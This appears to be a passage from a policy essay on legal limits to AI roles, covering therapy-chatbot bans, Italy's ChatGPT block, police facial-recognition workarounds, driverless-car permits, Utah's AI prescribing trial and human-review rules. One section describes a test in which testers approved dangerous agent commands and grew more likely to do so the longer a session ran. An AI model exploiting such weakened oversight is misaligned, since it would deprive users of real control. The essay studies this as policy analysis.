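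Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada laws on behalf of social workers, gave Shastri the opposite view. He argued that not everyone who feels sad needs a therapist, but that offering a bot to someone with suicidal thoughts because professionals are scarce is "such a privileged position". The Therabot trial is weak evidence against his view, because a person monitored every interaction and stepped in when a reply was harmful, and the apps in Apple's store generally don't work that way. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association thought that chatbots grounded in science and monitored by humans could help people before they reached a crisis, but saw none on the commercial market in 2025.

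Some supporters also wanted to protect the jobs of behavioural health providers. The state's announcement, IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), listed this among the law's benefits. Rinehart (2025), in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, an article for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, saw economic protectionism mixed with legitimate safety concerns. These mixed motives are a reason to scrutinise the law, but they do not show whether patients are better or worse off.

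An uninsured person in Illinois lost Ash but kept ChatGPT, though both sides tend to argue as if the ban removed AI support altogether. How much the ban harms or protects that person depends on how the two products compare. Ash's makers think the state left people with the more dangerous one. But a 2025 study led by Nick Haber of Stanford found that therapy-focused chatbots did worse than general models on basic safety benchmarks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It*. When a user who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges in New York, one of the therapy chatbots gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers. The study covered a group of products in 2025, so it doesn't establish whether Ash in particular is more dangerous than ChatGPT.

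KFF also found that nearly 60% of the adults who had used a chatbot for mental health did not follow up with a professional. Some may have had no access to one, while others may have skipped care they could have had. The survey does not distinguish between these two groups, and a ban would affect them in opposite ways.

The Illinois case suggests that a ban affects companies that sell a product for the forbidden role much more than people who use a general system informally. The companies have to leave the market or rename the product. A ban should also affect institutions such as clinics and police departments, because they have budgets, records and licences to lose. The Italian case tests whether general systems are that hard for a ban to reach, and the police bans test the assumption about institutions.

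### Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, four months after its release. The authority saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data used to train the model. Italians lost access for about four weeks. The block covered all uses of one product, rather than restricting the roles that AI systems could take on.

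The best evidence on what users did comes from Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. They followed more than 36,000 people in Italy, Austria, France and Spain who used GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. For each user, they recorded whether there was any productive activity on each of four working days before the block and four after it. They then compared the change in Italy with the change in the other three countries, to cancel out anything that affected all four equally.

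Across all users, the block had no detectable effect on output. The estimated effect was a rise of 0.6 percentage points on a base of 23%, well within the margin of error. But Italians' likelihood of closing "issues", the bug reports and tasks attached to a project, fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%, or by roughly a third.

Less experienced programmers, those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, became more productive. They were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect shrank after two days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that these programmers had been losing time to wrong answers they could not recognise, but concede that ChatGPT may simply have distracted them.

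These results replaced a much more dramatic finding in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which reported a 50% fall in software releases over the first two business days, from a sample of about 8,000 users. Releases are rare, and the fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. The paper's broader measures of output showed no significant change.

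To measure circumvention of the block, the two economists compared Italy with other EU countries. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on the first working day after the block and were about 21 points higher on average over the week. These points measure relative search interest, not the percentage of Italians searching. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that hides where a user is, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor connections barely changed.

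Some Italians clearly tried to get around the block, but Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on actual VPN use and could not see which programmers had been using ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard all remained accessible. A programmer whose output held steady might have used a VPN, switched to Copilot, or never relied on ChatGPT. The study therefore cannot show how many people stopped using AI for code. It also covers four working days, with models that are long out of date.

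The block affected share prices more than programmers' output. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* summarises a study by Jeremy Bertomeu and three colleagues, which found that the shares of Italian firms more exposed to generative AI lagged those of comparable European firms by about 9% during the block. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, and in April 2023 nobody knew how long the block would last or whether other countries would follow.

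On 11 April the Garante (2023) gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet conditions on transparency, people's rights over their data and the legal basis for processing it. OpenAI restored access to ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April. By then it had published a page for users and non-users about the personal data it trained on, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023). The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reported that people could also keep their data out of training and object through a form.

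The later fine achieved less than the block. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, and a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. According to Diritto.it's *OpenAI, annullata la sanzione del Garante privacy*, the court held that the case should have passed to the Irish authority once OpenAI had established a base in Ireland. The court did not rule on most of the alleged violations.

Italy's experience narrows the sceptics' claim about general-purpose systems. Its regulator could reach the provider of a general chatbot within days and get changes within a month. But it did so by switching off every use of ChatGPT at once, and the service came back able to fill all the same roles. To stop therapy in the same way, Illinois would have to cut people off from every other use too, including help with spelling and spreadsheets. To stop only therapy, it would need OpenAI to recognise and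 refuse one kind of conversation, which is much harder to order.

### Police facial recognition in American cities

By May 2024, 21 American cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to ban police use of facial recognition, according to a trade association's count. These bans should be an easy case for legal limits on AI's roles, because the role is narrow, the software is a specialised product, and the user is a public body that answers to the council that passed the ban.

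The Markup (2021), a news organisation, examined 17 of the bans and found police who believed they could still use results from other agencies. MacMillan (2024) reported for the Washington Post that San Francisco's police had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since the city's ban took effect in 2019, to identify suspects in robberies, stabbings and an assault. None of the searches returned a match. A police spokesman admitted that the requests broke the city's ordinance, but the department faced no consequences from the city.

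The workaround was more productive in Austin. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers received the results of at least 13 searches from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away that had access to Clearview AI, a search engine for faces. The Austin officers had explicitly asked for at least six. Most of the searches went through one Leander officer, whom Austin officers recommended to each other as someone who could help. Clearview forbids customers to share access and began restricting the export of results in 2023, but the Leander officer appears to have copied the images into emails. At least some of the searches seem to have produced hits, and prosecutors charged one man with aggravated assault after an Austin officer recognised him in the photos.

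The five requests and 13 results are minimum counts, because investigators rarely mention facial recognition in their reports and prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants about it. If the counts were complete, they would be small for two large police forces, and the bans would have had a substantial effect, reducing routine use to occasional requests for help from other forces. San Francisco's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, alleged that officers also sent out "be on the lookout" fliers, expecting other forces to run the faces without being asked. The police department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Nobody has compared the number of searches before and after a ban, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

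New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020 and loosened the ban in 2022 to permit limited use in investigations, but still prohibited its use as a "surveillance tool". Police nevertheless worked in secret for two years with Project NOLA, a private organisation with a network of about 5,000 cameras. The newer cameras could recognise faces live and alert the operator when someone on a watch list walked past. The system contributed to dozens of arrests.

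New Orleans police were supposed to pause their live face recognition programme after the Washington Post exposed it in 2025. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, cites emails showing that officers were still sending photographs to Project NOLA in November 2025, seven months into the pause. Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against the technology, but the emails came from the police department. The city council considered but did not pass a law that would have endorsed the programme. A local campaigner complained in *It is time for New Orleans to pause on surveillance technology* (The Lens, September 2026) that nobody had been held accountable.

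Outsiders were mainly responsible for exposing these breaches. San Francisco's came to light when a watchdog group gave the Post an annual report on surveillance technology that the police must submit to the county's board of supervisors. Austin's came to light through public records requests and anonymous sources. In New Orleans, journalists uncovered the programme, and Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, then obtained thousands of pages of records.

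Institutions are therefore harder to bind than assumed. A ban can stop a police department from buying software, since a purchase leaves a contract and an invoice, but it is much less effective against an officer who emails a friend in the next town. Project NOLA had no contract with the New Orleans police, and officers reached it through personal phones, texts and emails. Informal use inside an institution escapes the law for much the same reasons as use at home does.

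When Wollenweber filed complaints against the officers who had sent photographs, the New Orleans police dismissed the complaints, saying that such requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. Tighter drafting can close that loophole, as Austin's council did in 2020 by also prohibiting "information obtained" from the technology, but Austin's officers still made such requests to Leander.

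## Requiring approval before deployment

Under prior approval, a company must apply to an authority before deploying its system, whereas a city that bans police facial recognition has to discover breaches after they happen. The company describes what the system will do and submits evidence that it is safe. If the authority approves the application, it usually attaches conditions, such as limiting the system to certain streets or medicines, and asks for regular reports. The authority can later tighten those conditions, or suspend or withdraw the permission.

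### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required permits for testing self-driving cars since 2014. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to deploy its cars commercially. Under rules the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026, ordinary cars must cover 50,000 test miles in each testing phase. Heavy vehicles, which the state previously excluded, must cover 500,000. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the company must also prepare a safety case, a structured demonstration that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The new rules do not change the separate requirements that the state's Public Utilities Commission sets for robotaxi companies, as the law firm Covington notes in *California's New AV Rules Open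 Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

Fifty thousand miles of driving should be enough to show that a car handles junctions badly, but it shows almost nothing about fatal crashes, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death. The DMV therefore depends heavily on what it learns after granting a permit. Companies must report collisions, miles travelled, system failures, hard braking and cars that become stuck in the road. Police can send a company a notice of noncompliance when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. When emergency officials close off an area, the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes.

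The system's hardest test came under the older rules. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, trapped her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately. The main grounds given in California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) were that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise disputed the second. According to *Cruise Shuts Down Self-Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns*, the DMV said the company had at first withheld part of the crash video, while a spokesperson said Cruise had shared it swiftly and proactively.

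The suspension applied only in California, where Cruise could still test with a safety driver, but the company halted its robotaxis across the United States. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. The suspension probably hastened that decision, but the business was losing billions, and General Motors might have closed it anyway.

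Several features of driving helped the DMV. The cars operate on public streets, where bystanders can film them and police attend their crashes. Outsiders can't observe a therapy chatbot in the same way. One company held the permits, so nobody had to work out whether the software developer, the car's owner or the passenger was responsible. The DMV could also stop the service without first winning a court case. Its weak point was incident data, because Cruise controlled the footage. But the rules made misrepresentation a separate ground for suspension, so hiding evidence put the whole business at risk.

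Texas did not yet require such a permit in January 2026, when Tesla began giving some rides in Austin without an employee in the car. Around San Francisco, where Tesla had no permit for driverless operation, its ride service kept a person in the driver's seat. The comparison is rough, and other differences between the two cities may explain part of the contrast, but the permit requirement very probably changed what the company deployed.

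California's permit requirement has not kept driverless cars off the road. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 2,500 cars in the United States in November 2025, roughly 1,000 of them in the San Francisco Bay Area. The 2026 rules also let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in bad weather. This should make the DMV more willing to act, because it can respond to a moderate problem without shutting down a service that thousands of people use.

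### When medical software needs approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether software is a medical device mainly based on its intended use, an idea close to the EU's "intended purpose". Software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the FDA can infer this from labels, advertising and how the company sells it. Some devices need the FDA's permission before sale, but the agency exempts many low-risk ones.

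In 2016 Congress excluded software for maintaining a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a medical device, as long as the software has nothing to do with diagnosing or treating disease. It also excluded some software that advises doctors, provided the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This second exclusion does not cover software that advises patients directly.

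In January 2026, the FDA loosened two guidance documents on which health products it regulates as medical devices. *Clinical Decision Support Software* now gives developers more room to offer a doctor a single recommendation where only one option makes clinical sense. *General Wellness* now treats some wearables that estimate blood pressure as wellness products, as long as the company sells them for wellness and not for diagnosis. Neither document creates a category for general chatbots, so a chatbot's status still depends largely on what its provider claims. An app sold for checking whether moles are cancerous is a device, but a general chatbot may answer the same question about the same photograph without FDA review if its provider has not promoted it for that purpose.

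### Utah's trial of AI prescribing

State law normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe medicine, so an AI system needs an exemption to do so. A 2024 Utah law allows the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to suspend enforcement of particular rules for one company while that company tests a product. The best-known test involves Doctronic, a start-up whose chatbot renews existing prescriptions for $4 each. The patient chooses a medicine and answers questions, and the system checks a national pharmacy database. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

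The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a 12-month term and requires the company to report every month how many requests the AI accepted and refused, and how often physicians agreed. The company must also report complaints and any harm it learns of. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and injured patients keep their legal remedies.

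Physician review of Doctronic's AI prescription refill system in Utah is meant to decrease in stages. Doctronic's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). After that, the system involves a clinician only when its own rules require it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage differently, as a check on a 10% sample.

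The list of about 190 medicines leaves out controlled substances and injectables. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) stated that the list also excluded drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. But Nonalgorithmic points out that the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine that patients need blood tests to use safely. The memorandum itself proposed requiring recent laboratory values before the AI could renew certain blood thinners.

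Fierce Healthcare reports results from the first five months, when physicians still had to authorise every request. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Doctronic's figure of 97% also counts recommendations that only a second physician approved. Both physicians had doubts about the remaining 3%, roughly. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's decisions not to renew too cautious.

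The trial is still small. According to figures from the radio station KUER, cited by Nonalgorithmic, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, and both reviewers disagreed with it over safety in 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed. Doctronic says there have been no adverse events, but a system that harmed one patient in 200 would still have about a 5% chance of completing 600 renewals without harming anyone. In the first phase, physicians also authorised renewals before they went out, so a clean record there reflects the work of both the AI and the doctors. The physicians who produced the early agreement figures worked for Doctronic. The state has since begun its own review, using ten volunteer clinicians.

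Evidence of benefit is even weaker. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had no robust data on benefits, because the company would measure most outcomes in later phases.

The state has used its power to change the conditions, though slowly. In its May memorandum, the office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and adding screening questions for blood thinners. It also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and each claim was capped at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. According to Nonalgorithmic, a 31 August article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration.

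Utah's medical licensing board learned of the trial from the news after it had begun, and 11 members asked the state to halt it. The state refused. In October, it approved three more health trials. One of the companies, Nolla Health, had met the board before the approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of its prescriptions. Nolla's system writes first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A physician checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then at least 10% each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

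An approval requirement does little if the regulator decides that it does not apply. The federal approval system has played little part in Doctronic's case. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that in January the FDA described the Utah programme as outside its remit. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that some experts think Doctronic's product falls under the FDA's authority, and that the company's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission.

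### Does caution slow AI where it is dangerous?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would expect trials like Utah's to move slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a capability, building products with it, and the spread of those products through society. They argue that the last step takes decades for most important technologies because people and institutions have to change how they work. It is slowest where errors are dangerous, they say, because hospitals and courts want systems they can understand and test, and regulators demand evidence. In an earlier study of about 50 systems that predict people's behaviour for consequential decisions, such as bail, they found that most used simple statistical methods that were decades old.

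Driverless cars fit this account, since California had required permits for twelve years by the time it opened its roads to heavy driverless trucks. Driving is also a hard technical problem, so the permits do not explain the whole delay. The Tesla comparison is stronger evidence because it holds the company constant. Utah also fits this account, since general chatbots could discuss medicines fluently long before 2026, but the AI authorised to renew prescriptions there completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months.

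Mental health support fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument poorly. It can be a matter of life and death, yet many Americans in KFF's survey had turned to AI for it, and no authority had to approve general chatbots for that purpose first. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that much of this use is shallow, more like reading a self-help book than seeing a therapist. That may be true of many users, but probably not of those who tell a chatbot they want to die.

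The difference seems to be who controls access to the role. An authority can stop an unapproved system from driving or prescribing, because a car needs a public road and a prescription needs a pharmacist who will honour it. A system can offer comfort or advice to any willing listener without anyone else's cooperation. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore holds best for roles that already had a gatekeeper, and a role can be dangerous without having one.

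### Approving a whole model

If nobody controls access to a role, a government could try to review the model before anyone uses it. Existing state laws require much less. They mainly require developers to implement and publish safety frameworks, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Three proposals in Congress go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the news outlet Transformer. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed another plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). None of these four proposals has become law.

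| Proposal | What triggers review | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The planned release of an advanced model | The federal regulator, whose approval the developer needs before release |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | In the July version, training with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for larger developers | The Commerce Department, in the July version only when catastrophic risk is imminent |
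| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Ongoing work at AI companies, with government evaluators inside them | The federal government, which could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Amodei's plan | Risky training, and the use of a much stronger model to build the next one | The government, which could block training; a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before the stronger model helps build its successor |

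Only the MONITOR Act closely resembles a Californian driving permit, because it keeps a model off the market until the regulator approves it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may release a model unless the government intervenes. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, the July version relied first on licensed private organisations to assess whether each very large developer's safety framework was adequate, and on an outside auditor to certify that the company followed it. Amodei's plan and the SAFE AI draft also cover training and internal use, when a dangerous system could cause harm before any release.

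These proposals also apply a narrower test than the DMV does. Office of Representative Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a model contributing materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Helping someone release a biological weapon could meet that definition, but giving bad therapy to one person at a time could not. A model could therefore pass such a test and still take on any role in which it does smaller harms.

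Critics say such plans favor the largest companies. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The worry is reasonable, since Anthropic could afford compliance costs that might ruin a small rival. Supporters can reply that the heaviest duties in a bill like FRONTIER fall only on the largest developers. Wealth also doesn't guarantee that a company keeps its permits, since Cruise lost its permits despite General Motors' money.

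The Utah office that judges Doctronic's safety belongs to a programme that also aims to help entrepreneurs. The office recommended the less strict of two proposed conditions on access to medical records. Doctronic must encourage patients to share their records or see a doctor by video, but patients can decline both. The licensing board that wanted to stop the trial is made up largely of people whose profession the AI might partly replace. An authority may favour the company or its competitors, so outside review of the data matters more than usual.

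Approval also delays useful products. Utah's memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed, and Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) presents doctors' resistance as an obstacle to affordable care. If easier renewals prevented even a small share of those deaths, a long delay would result in avoidable deaths. The trial has not yet shown that easier renewals prevent deaths. Delaying a general-purpose model affects more uses, because a review prompted by the risk of biological weapons would also delay the model's use for homework and spreadsheets.

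Legislators can limit the delay with a deadline, but then they must decide what happens when the reviewer misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed framework that required a government evaluation before release. The evaluator could not block the model, and the developer could release it if the evaluator ran out of time. Under such a rule, a government could weaken the review by underfunding the evaluator. If the model must instead wait until the review is finished, understaffing delays every product. A short deadline that the agency can extend for stated reasons would be a compromise, though the agency would still need enough qualified staff to test each new model.

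The objection about coverage is the hardest to answer, because nobody can test a general-purpose model in every role it might fill. Reviewers can test only for a few extreme dangers and leave ordinary roles to separate rules, much as Wang and colleagues recommend. The review then becomes manageable but loses most of its value as a way to restrict roles.

Staged release would preserve more of it. A provider could offer the model to a limited group, report what happened, and then expand, as Waymo and Doctronic have to. This is less reliable for chatbots because a self-driving car's next 50,000 miles on the same streets will be fairly similar to its last, whereas a chatbot's next million users may want something that the first group never tried. If a later stage goes badly, the regulator can order the provider to switch off a hosted model, but the provider can't switch off copies of an open-weight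 model that others have downloaded.

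## Requiring a human to decide

In Utah's prescribing trial, doctors check fewer of the AI's renewals as the trial goes on. Requiring a human to decide makes such a check permanent, so AI can prepare a decision but not make it alone. Colorado applies this requirement to treatment plans that AI drafts for therapists, and governments are debating a version for weapons. The requirement appeals to legislators because it lets them allow AI into a role without handing the role over. How much it restricts AI depends on what the human reviewer does, which researchers have tested with many reviewers.

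### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. A company may automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the decision.

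In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to use the word "solely" as a loophole by placing an employee between the computer and the customer. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

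The court read "decision" broadly enough to cover SCHUFA's automated calculation of a credit score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The judges held that where lenders draw that strongly on a score, calculating it is itself an automated decision, which the law prohibits unless one of the exceptions applies. Under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would have owed the woman no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

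Article 22 therefore now applies to credit scoring even when a bank clerk signs each decision, if the clerk always follows the score. But as Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, pointed out, this result depends on a factual finding. The court did not say what would follow if banks refused 70% of low scorers and lent to the rest. Article 22 would probably cover an employer who ranks forty applicants with a chatbot and always interviews the top five. If the employer sometimes interviews the applicant ranked eleventh, a regulator would need to know how often, and only the employer has those records.

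The article may change. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that the Commission proposed weakening it and that an early compromise draft among the member states omitted this proposal. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the member states have since agreed a negotiating position on the wider package, but that talks cannot start until the Parliament has settled its own.

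### Wording the human's part

Article 22 forbids a decision made without a person but doesn't specify what the person must do. Article 14 of the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

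Human oversight depends on both the provider, who designs the screen, and the employer, who sets the overseer's caseload. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that the Act places the duty to enable awareness of automation bias on providers. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither provision sets a caseload, and a person can know about a bias and still give in to it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a system has a stop button, but only an experiment would show whether overseers press it at the right moment.

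Article 14 specifies a number of human reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, although they are the bodies most likely to detain someone over a wrong match.

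Italy's Law 132, in force since 10 October 2025, reserves certain tasks for people. According to Baker Botts' *Italy's AI law*, courts may use AI for administration and logistics, but only judges may interpret the law, assess the facts and order measures. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas* lists chatbots and tools for mapping case law among the permitted aids. The test is looser for lawyers and other professionals. According to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, their own intellectual work must prevail over the AI's, and they must tell clients that they used it. The statute makes judges responsible for their judgments, but a judge who adopted an AI summary of the evidence without opening the file would probably be hard to detect.

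American states have concentrated on health insurers. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) reports that seven states passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026, bringing the total to more than a dozen. Although the wording of such laws varies in important ways, Holland & Knight finds that they share one principle: insurers may use AI to assist them but may not rely on it as the sole basis for denying care.

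Nebraska's law forbids an algorithm to be the "sole basis" of a denial, which leaves the same loophole as "solely" in Article 22. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, goes further by requiring a medical director to exercise "independent medical judgement", as quoted in *Can AI Replace Doctors* (Arizona State Law Journal, 2026). The director must hold an active Arizona licence and explain in writing why the insurer denied the treatment, according to an Arizona House of Representatives summary. Utah will require independent judgement from January 2027, and its insurers will have to disclose their use of AI to the state's insurance department, according to National Law Review.

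Texas has the strictest law. S.B. 815 bars an automated system from making a denial "wholly or partly", though insurers may still use AI for administrative support and fraud detection. The American Medical Association adds that the state's insurance commissioner may audit and inspect the tools. In Nebraska, an insurer can presumably let software recommend a denial and have a doctor confirm it, but in Texas the recommendation itself may break the law. All four states' provisions target denials, so an insurer can leave approvals to software. None of them sets a minimum time for reviewing each case.

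### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an insurer's AI issues 1,000 decisions a day and two reviewers split them. If each reviewer works eight hours without breaks, they have about 58 seconds for each decision. That may be enough to notice that a claim names the wrong patient, but it isn't enough to read a medical history. At ten minutes per case, the insurer would need 21 reviewers.

In 2023, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, and its software was much simpler than current AI. But if the report is accurate, a doctor signed every denial, so a rule against denials made "solely" by machine might have changed nothing.

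A reviewer who has enough time still needs to see the information behind the decision. A bank clerk who sees only a SCHUFA score can't tell whether it is based on somebody else's unpaid bill. The reviewer also needs the competence to judge the case, which is presumably why Arizona requires a licensed doctor, and the authority to change the outcome without asking a manager.

Employers can undermine a requirement that a human decide, even unintentionally, by making it harder to overrule the AI. If an insurer counts cases closed per hour and makes reviewers fill in a form to overrule the AI, careful reviewers look slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. This effect may help patients under Arizona's law, because a doctor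 who denies treatment has to write an explanation.

The best recent figures on habitual approval come from programming. Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets an AI agent write and run code, traditionally asked the user's permission before risky steps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. That figure alone proves little, since most of the requests were probably harmless. But when the agent asked users to approve a whole plan, they rejected it 39% of the time, so they do push back when the question is worth their attention.

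Anthropic also had a research vendor run a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers probably refused less often because they had little to lose and were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that constant prompts are unnecessary. These caveats do less to explain the decline within sessions, which could also affect an insurance doctor reviewing the two-hundredth case of the day.

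Anthropic responded by making the automated check the default on most of its plans. This moved users from what *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls "in the loop", where a person approves each decision, to "on the loop", where a person watches and steps in for exceptions. A software company is free to make that change, but an insurer in Arizona is not, even if its automated check outperformed its doctors. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

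### Do reviewers correct the machine?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, raised the main doubts in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require of them. He also argued that the policies help agencies justify using faulty algorithms, because an agency can point to the human in charge. His evidence came from older, simpler tools, such as scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

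Newer studies find that language models can both improve and harm human decisions. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 physicians' answers with and without AI assistance. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with assistance. But when the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer 92% of the time if the advice came without a supporting citation and only 35% of the time if it came with one. Citations also made physicians more willing to accept correct advice, so an insurer or hospital that removed citations would lose that benefit.

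The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were harder to sway. They judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, and in 560 assessments with AI support they switched their answer to agree with the AI only 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, though the resulting errors were larger.

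How worrying these results are depends partly on who was tested. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias tested experts on work that resembled their own. This suggests that Arizona's medical directors may be less prone to the bias, although the physicians who were misled by citations were experts too.

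Reviewers may also accept some errors more readily than others. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which teachers accepted wrongly harsh grades more often when they believed an AI rather than a person had given them. If insurance doctors share that tendency, they would be more likely to accept an AI's wrongful denials, and denials are the decisions that the state laws send them to review.

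Judges vary in how often they follow an algorithm's advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, cites a research trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and studies in which judges often overrode such tools. One study found that some judges did better than the algorithm. Requiring a human to decide can therefore improve decisions if the human is one of those judges, but legislators don't know in advance which judges will be.

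### Do reviewers correct discrimination?

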